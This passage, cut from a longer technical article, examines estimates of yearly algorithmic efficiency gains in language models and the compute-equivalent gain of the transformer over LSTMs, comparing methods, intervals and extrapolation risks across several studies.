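The eight-month estimate uses data only up to 2023 and is based only on how well models predict text. Later estimates use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so they also include some of the gains from training after the main run. They cover models released up to late 2025, and their central figures are mostly higher, from about 3× to about 60× a year. Their intervals are roughly as wide as those of the older estimates.

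### One scale for 38 benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. At first nearly every model fails it, and before long nearly every good model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long series, using the models that took several of them as links:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

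Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve as in the image-classification formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Every model has scores on at least four benchmarks. Adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties would not change any prediction, so the scale needs a reference point. Ho, Denain and colleagues give WinoGrande, an easy test of which noun a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, for a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 (2025) has a capability of 2.65, for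 a predicted score of 93%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Neither dates nor compute enter this first fit. They come in at the second step:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of $e$, and $b_m$ the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, one can describe the progress in two ways. With the same compute, capability rises by $\Delta b$. For the same capability, the compute needed falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With their central values, $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, the first figure is about 0.3 units a year and the second is about 6×.

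The second figure is much more sensitive to errors, because calculating it requires dividing by $k$ and then exponentiating. Both figures also assume that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that this kind of model is misspecified because most past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too few models at different scales to test for it.

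### Twelve models and a slope

To separate the effect of compute from that of time, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated $k$ within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three families had enough data. All three were versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each.

| Family | $k$ | $\Delta b$ per year | Compute reduction per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
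| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The published range for the whole method, 1× to 50×, runs from the lowest end of the rows' intervals to the highest. It isn't a confidence interval, and it is too narrow in one respect, because each row's interval reflects the scatter of $b$ over time but treats $k$ as exactly known, although $k$ comes from a line through four points. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

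They also estimated $k$ in two ways from all the models with compute figures. Fitting a single line to all of them gives $k = 0.22$ and a yearly reduction of 2.7×, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. This reduction is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes all of the improvement to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×, which does not overlap the first. The methods differ slightly in which models they use to measure the change over time, but the main difference is how they divide the improvement between compute and date, and neither interval includes that uncertainty.

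The estimate also depends on which models define the frontier. The 6× figure is based on models that set records for capability. Using models that set records for $b$ instead gives 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

### Ten overlapping bands

Appendix C.2 of the paper checks the result without estimating $k$. The method starts with the first model in a capability band 0.3 units wide, then selects each later model in the band that used less compute than all earlier ones. If at least three models qualify, the slope of a line fitted through them gives the yearly reduction in compute.

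| Capability band | Models | Compute reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median is 10×, reasonably close to the main estimate. But the bands overlap heavily, so there are far fewer than ten independent measurements, and the 300× and 400× results probably come from mostly the same models. The bands are also wide. At $k = 0.168$, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute, or a year of progress at the central rate. A later model near the bottom of a band can therefore look six times as efficient as an earlier one near the top, even if its design is no better.

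Short gaps between releases can also distort these estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly, that fivefold reduction would imply an efficiency gain of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, times per year.

The appendix also includes the reverse check, which holds compute within a narrow range. Across 19 compute levels, with three to ten models each, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At $k = 0.168$, that median is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 11× a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider both checks less reliable than the family method.

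### Sixty-fold or sixteen-fold

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) prefers the direct method, arguing that a slope from twelve Llama models is no better supported. Scher combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, Scher fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

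| Index threshold | Record-setting models | Compute reduction per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement. The weighted average of the logarithms gives 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title. Equal weights would give about 30×, and the median is 16×. Removing the row for the threshold of 45 while keeping the same weights lowers the weighted average to about 25× but leaves the median at 16×.

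The series for the threshold of 45 covers less than seven months. It starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less compute. Scher points out that no real tenfold improvement happened in that week, but that the slope stays very steep (more than 3,000× a year) without Grok 3.

The median can be more sensitive to unreliable data than the weighted average. Scher's main analysis uses only the more trustworthy compute estimates. Including every available estimate adds Grok 4 to the data, and four of the top thresholds then show reductions of between 10<sup>8</sup>× and 10<sup>16</sup>× per year. Those thresholds have zero weight, so the weighted average hardly changes, at 55×, but the median rises to 70×.

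The thresholds share many models as well. GPT-4 is the first model in the series for thresholds 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier, weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. Some of those models might have reached the lowest thresholds with much less compute, so Scher gives the two lowest thresholds less weight.

Scher combines the 16× and 60× estimates with other evidence to forecast that, over the following year, the compute needed to reach a given score will fall by 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A DeepSeek model from September 2025 scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Scher expected that a year later a model could score 65 with as little as about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

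Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, replied that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were responsible for the result. He added that a method giving answers between 1.15× and 10<sup>16</sup>× could not be reliable. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and got 44× by weighting and 16× by the median. Shah accepted that his objection about the two models was wrong, but he thought the fall from 57× to 44× was large for removing two data points, and he preferred the median.

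Their forecasts were close. Shah expected about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the same target, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval equivalent to about 4-fold to 63-fold. Shah also agreed that 3× a year is too low for this kind of progress, but still expected benchmark scores to overstate that progress.

Scher lists as a limitation that Artificial Analysis labels some of the older scores as estimates without explaining how it made them. Another commenter thought this deserved more attention. Restricting the data to July 2024 and later gives rates of 17× by the median and about 70× by weighting, so those older scores don't explain the high rates.

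### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Scher distinguishes two quantities that are both called algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is the amount by which better algorithms raise the best attainable capability for a given growth in compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it involves models nobody trained, such as a 2012 design with 2023 levels of compute.

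Catching up to a strong model can be faster than advancing the frontier, because developers can train smaller models on its outputs and competitors know that the capability is within reach. Matching last year's best model with a smaller one doesn't by itself show developers how to surpass it.

Mertens and colleagues find a large difference between progress at modest scores and progress at the top in their 809 models. The least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 to 85% for GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Using a regression, Mertens and colleagues estimate that the added compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

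They estimate a 7.5× gain shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year counting from the middle of the first of their three periods to the middle of the last. All of the gain came between the first and second periods, and the estimate for the third is slightly lower than for the second. Among the ten major developers alone, the shared gain is about 2.2× and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

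Evidence from fixed compute budgets also suggests slower or less even progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the high scores attainable at each level of pre-training compute and compared later models with limits fitted to earlier ones. On four of six benchmarks, the old limits still fit the later models to within two percentage points. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with a sixfold gain every year on all tasks. However, a limit fitted to thousands of models may not follow the few most efficient ones.

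### Reasoning models as a single large step

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models learn through additional training to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1.

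One estimate of o1's gain over GPT-4o uses an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against compute, fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, divided by GPT-4o's compute. It is about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models gives values between 1× and 100×, centred near 10×. About half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale, so roughly 3×) came from the additional training and the rest from longer thinking.

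The second half comes from extended thinking, which made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so users pay more each time they run the model. The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute and omits the extra compute used to run the model.

The gain from reasoning may also be larger than 9×, because later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, which probably makes the fitted curve too steep. The pairing of models is partly guesswork, since developers don't say which model they started from. The gain also depends on the task. For one Claude model, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable data showed essentially no improvement.

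Whether a tenfold gain broke the trend depends on how fast efficiency was already improving. The gain equals 27 months of progress at a halving time of eight months, about 15 months at 6× a year, and about nine months at 20× a year. Recent yearly rates also include this gain. If efficiency improved by 16× a year for two years, and reasoning contributed a tenfold step, the remaining improvement was about 5× a year. Forecasting that the 16× rate will continue means assuming another step of similar size every two years.

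Tests for an acceleration in AI capabilities give mixed results. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that capability grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. However, this change came several months before o1 appeared, and their test falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth measure uses unusual coding tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It shows no acceleration, but includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

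### Distillation, benchmark training and hidden compute

Distilled models such as DistilBERT seem to need less compute than they do if an estimate omits the compute for the larger teacher model. Whether this is an error depends on the estimate's purpose. Scher argues that a measure of catch-up should include distilled models, since developers can learn from existing models. An estimate of what the same compute could achieve without a teacher should exclude them.

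Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled. Including them lowered the central estimate only slightly, from 6× to 5×. This is weak evidence that distillation has little effect on the estimate, because developers often don't disclose distillation, and even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger one.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks raises scores on them more than it raises general ability. To look for this effect, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their announcements with benchmarks they don't report. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real and built up over two years, removing it would reduce the central rate from 6× to about 4×. The test can't detect training that raised scores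 on both groups of benchmarks.

Undisclosed compute may be the most serious of the three problems. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP from a website that publishes estimates for proprietary models. A commenter on Scher's post estimates about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one-twentieth as much. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without that website's estimates and reached the same broad conclusions.

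Errors of this size particularly affect Scher's method because it uses the lowest compute figure at each threshold. Even if true efficiency never changed, the lowest of many noisy estimates would keep falling as more models came out. An early version of the analysis estimated gains of about 200× a year because a few models had wrong compute figures. The analysis also lacks a reliable compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which might have reached the threshold of 45 before Grok 3 and with less compute. If so, the steepest line in the table would be less steep. Most of the figures omit compute used after pre-training, which Scher thinks is under 10% for most models but large for some, including Grok 4.

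### The newest estimates

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho gave a personal best guess of about 10× a year, including training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. Ho bases it partly on a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model's much better score on a general knowledge test implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

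The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is much lower, at about 2.5× a year with a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) and is an average of four earlier estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models rather than training them, because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about 3× a year to algorithms.

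Tadepalli's range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Its width is an average of the widths of the four source intervals, so it doesn't account for the disagreement between them. One of the four source estimates, about 1.09× a year for gains that don't depend on scale, lies outside the range.

| Estimate | Central gain per year | Interval | Type of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× | 95%, bootstrap (rounded to 4 to 25 months) |
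| Language-model loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 90% (Epoch AI's newsletter labels it 95%), several formulas pooled |
| Merged benchmark scale | 6× | 1× to 50× | Three 95% intervals combined |
| Catch-up forecast, December 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 80%, personal judgement |
| Overall guess, February 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 80%, personal judgement |
| Pooled rates, October 2026 | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 95%, simulation |

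The personal intervals cover only 80%, so comparing them directly with the others understates their width. If Scher's uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the matching 95% interval runs from about 0.6× to nearly 700×, which includes the possibility that efficiency gets worse over a year.

People who use these estimates sometimes leave out the intervals. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the rate as 3× to 60× a year. This range runs from the central loss-based estimate to Scher's weighted average, without the uncertainty around either. The paper examines how soon a small, unmonitored cluster of chips could train a model with a known dangerous capability. That depends on the catch-up rate, which the loss-based figure at the low end doesn't measure.

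## The transformer

The yearly rates so far average over many innovations, so they don't isolate the transformer's contribution. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it replaced recurrent networks, chiefly the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so later predictions can't use anything the summary has dropped. A transformer instead uses attention, which gives it direct access to the earlier tokens in its context and weights them by relevance. This makes better use of the preceding text, so a transformer can reach a given loss with fewer operations. During training it can also process all positions of a text at once, while an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. Processing positions in parallel uses modern chips more fully and shortens training, but it doesn't change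 the number of FLOP, so none of the gains below include this speedup.

### Two translation systems

The 61-fold gain in machine translation that Hernandez and Brown report comes from three numbers. Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train for English–French translation. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in total, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through:

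$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

The 20% is approximate. If the true figure were 15% or 25%, the gain would be 81× or 48×.

The choice of reference model matters more. LSTM-based translation improved a good deal between 2014 and 2017, and the 61-fold gain includes that improvement. Hernandez and Brown also compared the transformer with GNMT, a Google system only a year older. GNMT took 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, and the larger transformer matched it after 68% of a 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP training run, a gain of only 9×.

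GNMT was also built from LSTMs, but it had many layers and already used a form of attention to connect the original sentence to its translation. The 9× figure is the better measure of what the transformer added to the best translation system of its day, while the 61× figure is closer to a measure of three years of progress in the field. Dividing 61 by 9 doesn't give the exact progress between the two older systems, because the two comparisons have different quality targets.

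### A transformer factor in the regression

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from published language models by adding one coefficient to their formula. For transformers, they multiply the whole predicted loss by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$L = \sigma(\gamma)\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}\right)$$

The factor applies only to transformers. The data contain 103 transformers and 127 other models. In the fit, a transformer's loss is 5.4% lower (90% interval 3.8% to 6.9%) than that of a model of another design with the same size, data and date.

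To convert this into compute, Ho and colleagues calculate the loss that each design would reach with the same parameters and data, then find the change in parameters and data that would produce the same difference in loss. The ratio of the two values of $6ND$ is the compute-equivalent gain. They repeat the calculation on 100 bootstrap resamples.

| Version | Gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Gain at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
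|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 6.6× (3.2 to 28.2) | 7.2× (3.3 to 45.7) |
| NeurIPS, 90% interval | 8.4× (4.2 to 19.5) | 9.6× (4.3 to 34.5) |

The later intervals look narrower partly because they cover only 90%. The conclusion of the NeurIPS paper still gives the preprint's interval of 3× to 46×.

A 5.4% cut in loss is equivalent to almost ten times the compute only because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit. The two numbers imply a local scaling exponent of about 0.025. With the exponent of about 0.05 from the main fit, the same cut would be equivalent to only about 3× the compute. The uncertainty in the exponent also explains why the interval for the compute gain is much more lopsided than the one for the percentage.

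The regression also has to divide the improvement between the transformer and the passage of time, since the transformers are mostly the newer models. Adding the transformer factor moves the coefficient for yearly progress in parameter efficiency from about zero to −0.048. The interval for that coefficient includes zero, so the negative value is more likely a sign that the data can't separate the two effects well than that designs became steadily worse at using their parameters, apart from the one-time benefit of the transformer.

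The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues put the same factor into their other model structures, most gave roughly similar gains, but three gave notably larger ones. In the preprint, only one did. They conclude that the uncertainty between structures is plausibly fairly large, and the interval of 4.3× to 34.5× doesn't include it.

### About two years of progress

Ho and colleagues compare the transformer's 9.6-fold gain with their total gain of roughly 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The total is 14.4 doublings in nine years. The transformer's gain is 3.3 doublings, or 23% of the total, which is equivalent to about two years of progress at the average pace.

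The interval for the gain runs from 4.3× to 34.5×, equivalent to about 16 to 38 months of progress at the same pace. The pace is even less certain, with a pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months per doubling, so a 9.6× gain could represent anything from under six months of progress to about six years.

The comparison also counts the transformer twice, because the trend it is compared against already includes it. Removing its 3.3 doublings leaves 11.1, with an average halving time of 9.7 months instead of 7.5.

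Ho and colleagues give two reasons 9.6× might be too low. Transformers may have a larger advantage with contexts of more than about 1,000 tokens, and the regression doesn't control for context length. The transformer may also have made it practical to use far more compute, in which case some of the progress they attribute to growth in compute depended on the transformer.

### A scaling experiment with small models

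The regression assumes that a transformer's percentage advantage is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same sample of C4, a public collection of web text, to test whether the advantage grows with scale.

The models are very small, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 11.2 million for the LSTMs. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its best point. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the largest LSTM run about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

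The LSTM follows the best-performing designs from just before the transformer, with settings from a 2017 study of LSTM language models. Gundlach and colleagues left out variants that appeared after 2018. They also removed one of the 2017 settings, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout protects against memorising a small text, but it harms performance when every passage is new. Removing it lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9.

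They tuned the learning rate on at least four sizes of each design, first in coarse steps from 0.001 to 0.1 and then in finer ones, and put the same effort into every design. They then fitted a power law to the best values and used it to set the learning rate for the remaining sizes.

Each scaling law is a power law fitted to the loss minus a floor of 1.9. The fits used only points from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP upward where no other run of the same design had reached a lower loss with the same compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

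Gundlach and colleagues published the experiment in 2025 and revised it in 2026. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, and the last row is for a transformer scaled by the rule developers followed before 2022.

| Point of comparison | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Higher of two losses (5.3 in the first version) | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Lower loss (4.4 in the first version) | 26× | 29× |
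| Compute budgets of 2017 | 91× | about 77× |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the trend budget for 2023 | 725× | 352× |

The revision raised both gains at small scale and halved the gain at the largest scale. Slight changes in the slopes have this effect on an extrapolation. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, still uses the first version's 91×.

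The main comparison uses a modern transformer, so part of the gain comes from refinements made after the original design. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "Retro" transformer in which they reverted four of these refinements. In the paper's first version, the Retro transformer's gain over the LSTM was 4.69× at a loss of 5.3, compared with 6.28× for the modern design.

### Why different exponents make the gain grow

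The exponent determines how much extra compute each further reduction in loss takes. Lowering the part of the loss above the floor by 10% takes 3.1 times as much compute for the transformer and 4.8 times as much for the LSTM. Each such reduction therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by 1.55.

As the loss falls from 5.3 to 4.4, the part above the floor shrinks from 3.4 to 2.5, which is about three steps, so the gain should grow by a factor of about 3.6. In the revised measurements, the gain grows from 7.9× to 29×, a factor of 3.7.

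If the two exponents were equal, each step would require the same multiple of compute for both designs, and the gain would stay constant. The modern and Retro transformers come close to this, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so the later refinements improve efficiency by a similar factor at every scale the experiment covered.

To find the gain at any scale, one can write down the two fitted power laws, with $T$ for the transformer and $R$ for the recurrent LSTM:

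$$L_T = 1.9 + A_T\,C_T^{-0.093}, \qquad L_R = 1.9 + A_R\,C_R^{-0.067}$$

At equal loss the floors cancel:

$$A_T\,C_T^{-0.093} = A_R\,C_R^{-0.067}$$

The gain is $C_R/C_T$, the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's. Solving for it in terms of the transformer's compute gives

$$\frac{C_R}{C_T} = \left(\frac{A_R}{A_T}\right)^{1/0.067} C_T^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \propto C_T^{\,0.39}$$

so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

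The ratio $A_R/A_T$ is about 0.46, which is below 1, so the LSTM would be more efficient at very small scales. The lines cross near 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, far below anything in the experiment, so the exact crossing point means little. But a crossing at low compute fits the observation, which Ho and colleagues also cite, that older designs can do better than transformers when compute is scarce.

### Whose compute is held fixed

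The same equation can also be solved in terms of the LSTM's compute:

$$\frac{C_R}{C_T} = \left(\frac{A_R}{A_T}\right)^{1/0.093} C_R^{\,1\,-\,0.067/0.093} \propto C_R^{\,0.28}$$

The gain now grows only about 1.9-fold with every tenfold increase. Both formulas are correct, and they give the same gain at any particular loss. They differ at a given amount of compute because the gain depends on which design gets that amount.

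| Compute held fixed (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses it | Gain if the transformer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 7× | 15× |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 26× | 91× |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 94× | 550× |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 365× | 3,600× |

These gains are calculated from rounded coefficients and are for the modern transformer, with compute divided optimally between model size and data. In the last row, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP using 1/365 of that compute, while an LSTM would need 3,600 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with the same 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The second ratio is larger because the transformer reaches a lower loss with this budget, and the LSTM falls further behind as the target loss gets lower.

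Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain with the older method's compute held fixed, which leads to the smaller number. Their published 352× appears to be close to 365× only by coincidence. It fits a different calculation, which starts from the Retro transformer and fixes the transformer's compute. That gives about 1,300×, and dividing by 3.7, their estimate of what the older scaling rule wasted at this budget, gives 352×.

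Both conventions are valid. Fixing the transformer's compute is the right choice for estimating how much compute the transformer saved on models that developers actually trained, since nobody trained large LSTMs. It also matches the usual meaning of a compute-equivalent gain. But the two conventions give readings of the same pair of curves that differ by a factor of ten, which is larger than many of the statistical uncertainties in this literature, and readers can't tell from "352-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP" alone which convention applies.

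### Growth without new ideas

If developers trained the same transformer design every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, its efficiency would improve by about 70% a year relative to an LSTM, according to the fitted curves, but wouldn't improve relative to the previous year's transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make this point with a similar sequence of models, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to one reference algorithm and by 0% relative to another.

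*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* assumed for illustration that the transformer's advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025. With budgets growing 4.1× a year, the fitted curves imply that it grew about 46-fold if one fixes the transformer's compute, or about 16-fold if one fixes the LSTM's. The assumed growth is therefore lower than either estimate, provided that the curves hold that far out.

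This also helps to explain why the regression and the experiment disagree so much. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where Ho and colleagues find a gain of 9.6×, the fitted curves imply about 2,300× or 47,000×, depending on the convention. The regression counts most of the transformer's growing advantage as yearly progress, so its transformer factor captures little more than the advantage at typical scales in the data. To some extent the two studies divide the same progress differently, though that doesn't mean the larger figures are right.

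Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scale-dependent innovations are hard to recognise early because their gains look modest in small tests. The transformer is a fairly weak example of this, since its gain was already six- to eightfold at the smallest scale, while every other single change they tested gained less than 4×. Forethought adds that such innovations become easier to find as budgets grow. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

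### How far the curves can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, but say the scale is only slightly below that of the papers that first explored many of these innovations. This makes the comparison at small scale credible, but it gives little support to an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, an LSTM would need about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run of either design. Even the 29-fold gain probably involves some extrapolation. It comes from comparing, on the fitted curves, a transformer at about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP with an LSTM at about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is more than the LSTM runs seem to have used.

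Small errors in the exponents have large effects at this distance. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067 and its curve still passed through the same point at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, the gain of 3,600× would fall to about 1,500×. With an exponent of 0.064, it would rise to about 9,200×.

There is reason to doubt the slopes, because the composition of the fitted networks changes as they grow. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and a model stores a list of numbers for each. In the smallest models each list has 32 numbers, for a total of 1.6 million parameters, which is nearly the whole model. In the largest transformer these lists make up less than half of the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues note that Kaplan and colleagues misjudged how best to scale a transformer because they used small models and left out these vocabulary parameters. Gundlach and colleagues count all parameters,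 but they also use small models.

The transformers also gain layers as they become wider, from about 2 to 16, while every LSTM has a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues chose one layer because it worked noticeably better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. That is a good reason within the experiment, but developers would be unlikely to build an LSTM a thousand times larger with one layer, so the extrapolation may underestimate how well the LSTMs they would have built would perform.

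The objection that Gundlach and colleagues take most seriously is that their LSTMs may not have been tuned well enough. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they concede that extensive tuning at every size might narrow the gap with transformers or even change the exponents. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and LSTMs might need a similar effort. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed SGD, a simple training method, was inherently worse for transformers than the newer Adam, until a study found only a very small difference with the right settings.

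In reply, they point to the equal tuning effort and to agreement with other studies. Their transformer exponent of 0.094 in the first version is within the 0.092 to 0.106 range that another group found with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. This supports the transformer's exponent, which nobody seriously disputes, but the result depends just as much on the LSTM's exponent, which has no comparable check. Equal effort may also favour the transformer, because its default settings reflect years of other people's tuning.

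Short texts may bias the comparison against the transformer. All the models saw only 128 tokens at a time, so the transformers had little chance to benefit from long contexts. The LSTMs were also limited, because their training corrections reached back only 32 tokens. Longer texts would probably favour the transformer more, but it is unclear by how much.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper scaling exponent than LSTMs, as in their own experiment. They also cite a translation study that found little difference in data exponents between pure transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. The translation study is weak evidence against their result, because the hybrids may have kept whatever gives transformers their steeper exponent.

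The best outside check available is to compare the curves with gains at intermediate scales. Gundlach and colleagues compare their first estimate for 2017, 91×, with two others and call it slightly larger. One is a 60-fold gain that they credit to Ho and colleagues, who only quote the 61-fold translation result. The other is Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 20× to 50× at around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. At that scale, the revised curves give about 50× if the LSTM's compute is held fixed and about 220× if the transformer's is, so only the first convention agrees with that estimate.

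The translation systems offer a rougher test of the curves, because translation is a different task and each comparison involves a single pair of systems. The transformer used about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to match Seq2Seq. At that compute, the curves predict a gain of about 78×, fairly close to the measured 61×. It used about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to match GNMT, where the curves predict about 260× but the measured gain was 9×. This mismatch suggests that the curves overstate the transformer's lead over the best recurrent systems of 2016, which had more layers and used attention. The gains of several hundred or several thousand are relative to a plain one-layer LSTM, which nobody would have scaled up.

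## Compute-optimal scaling

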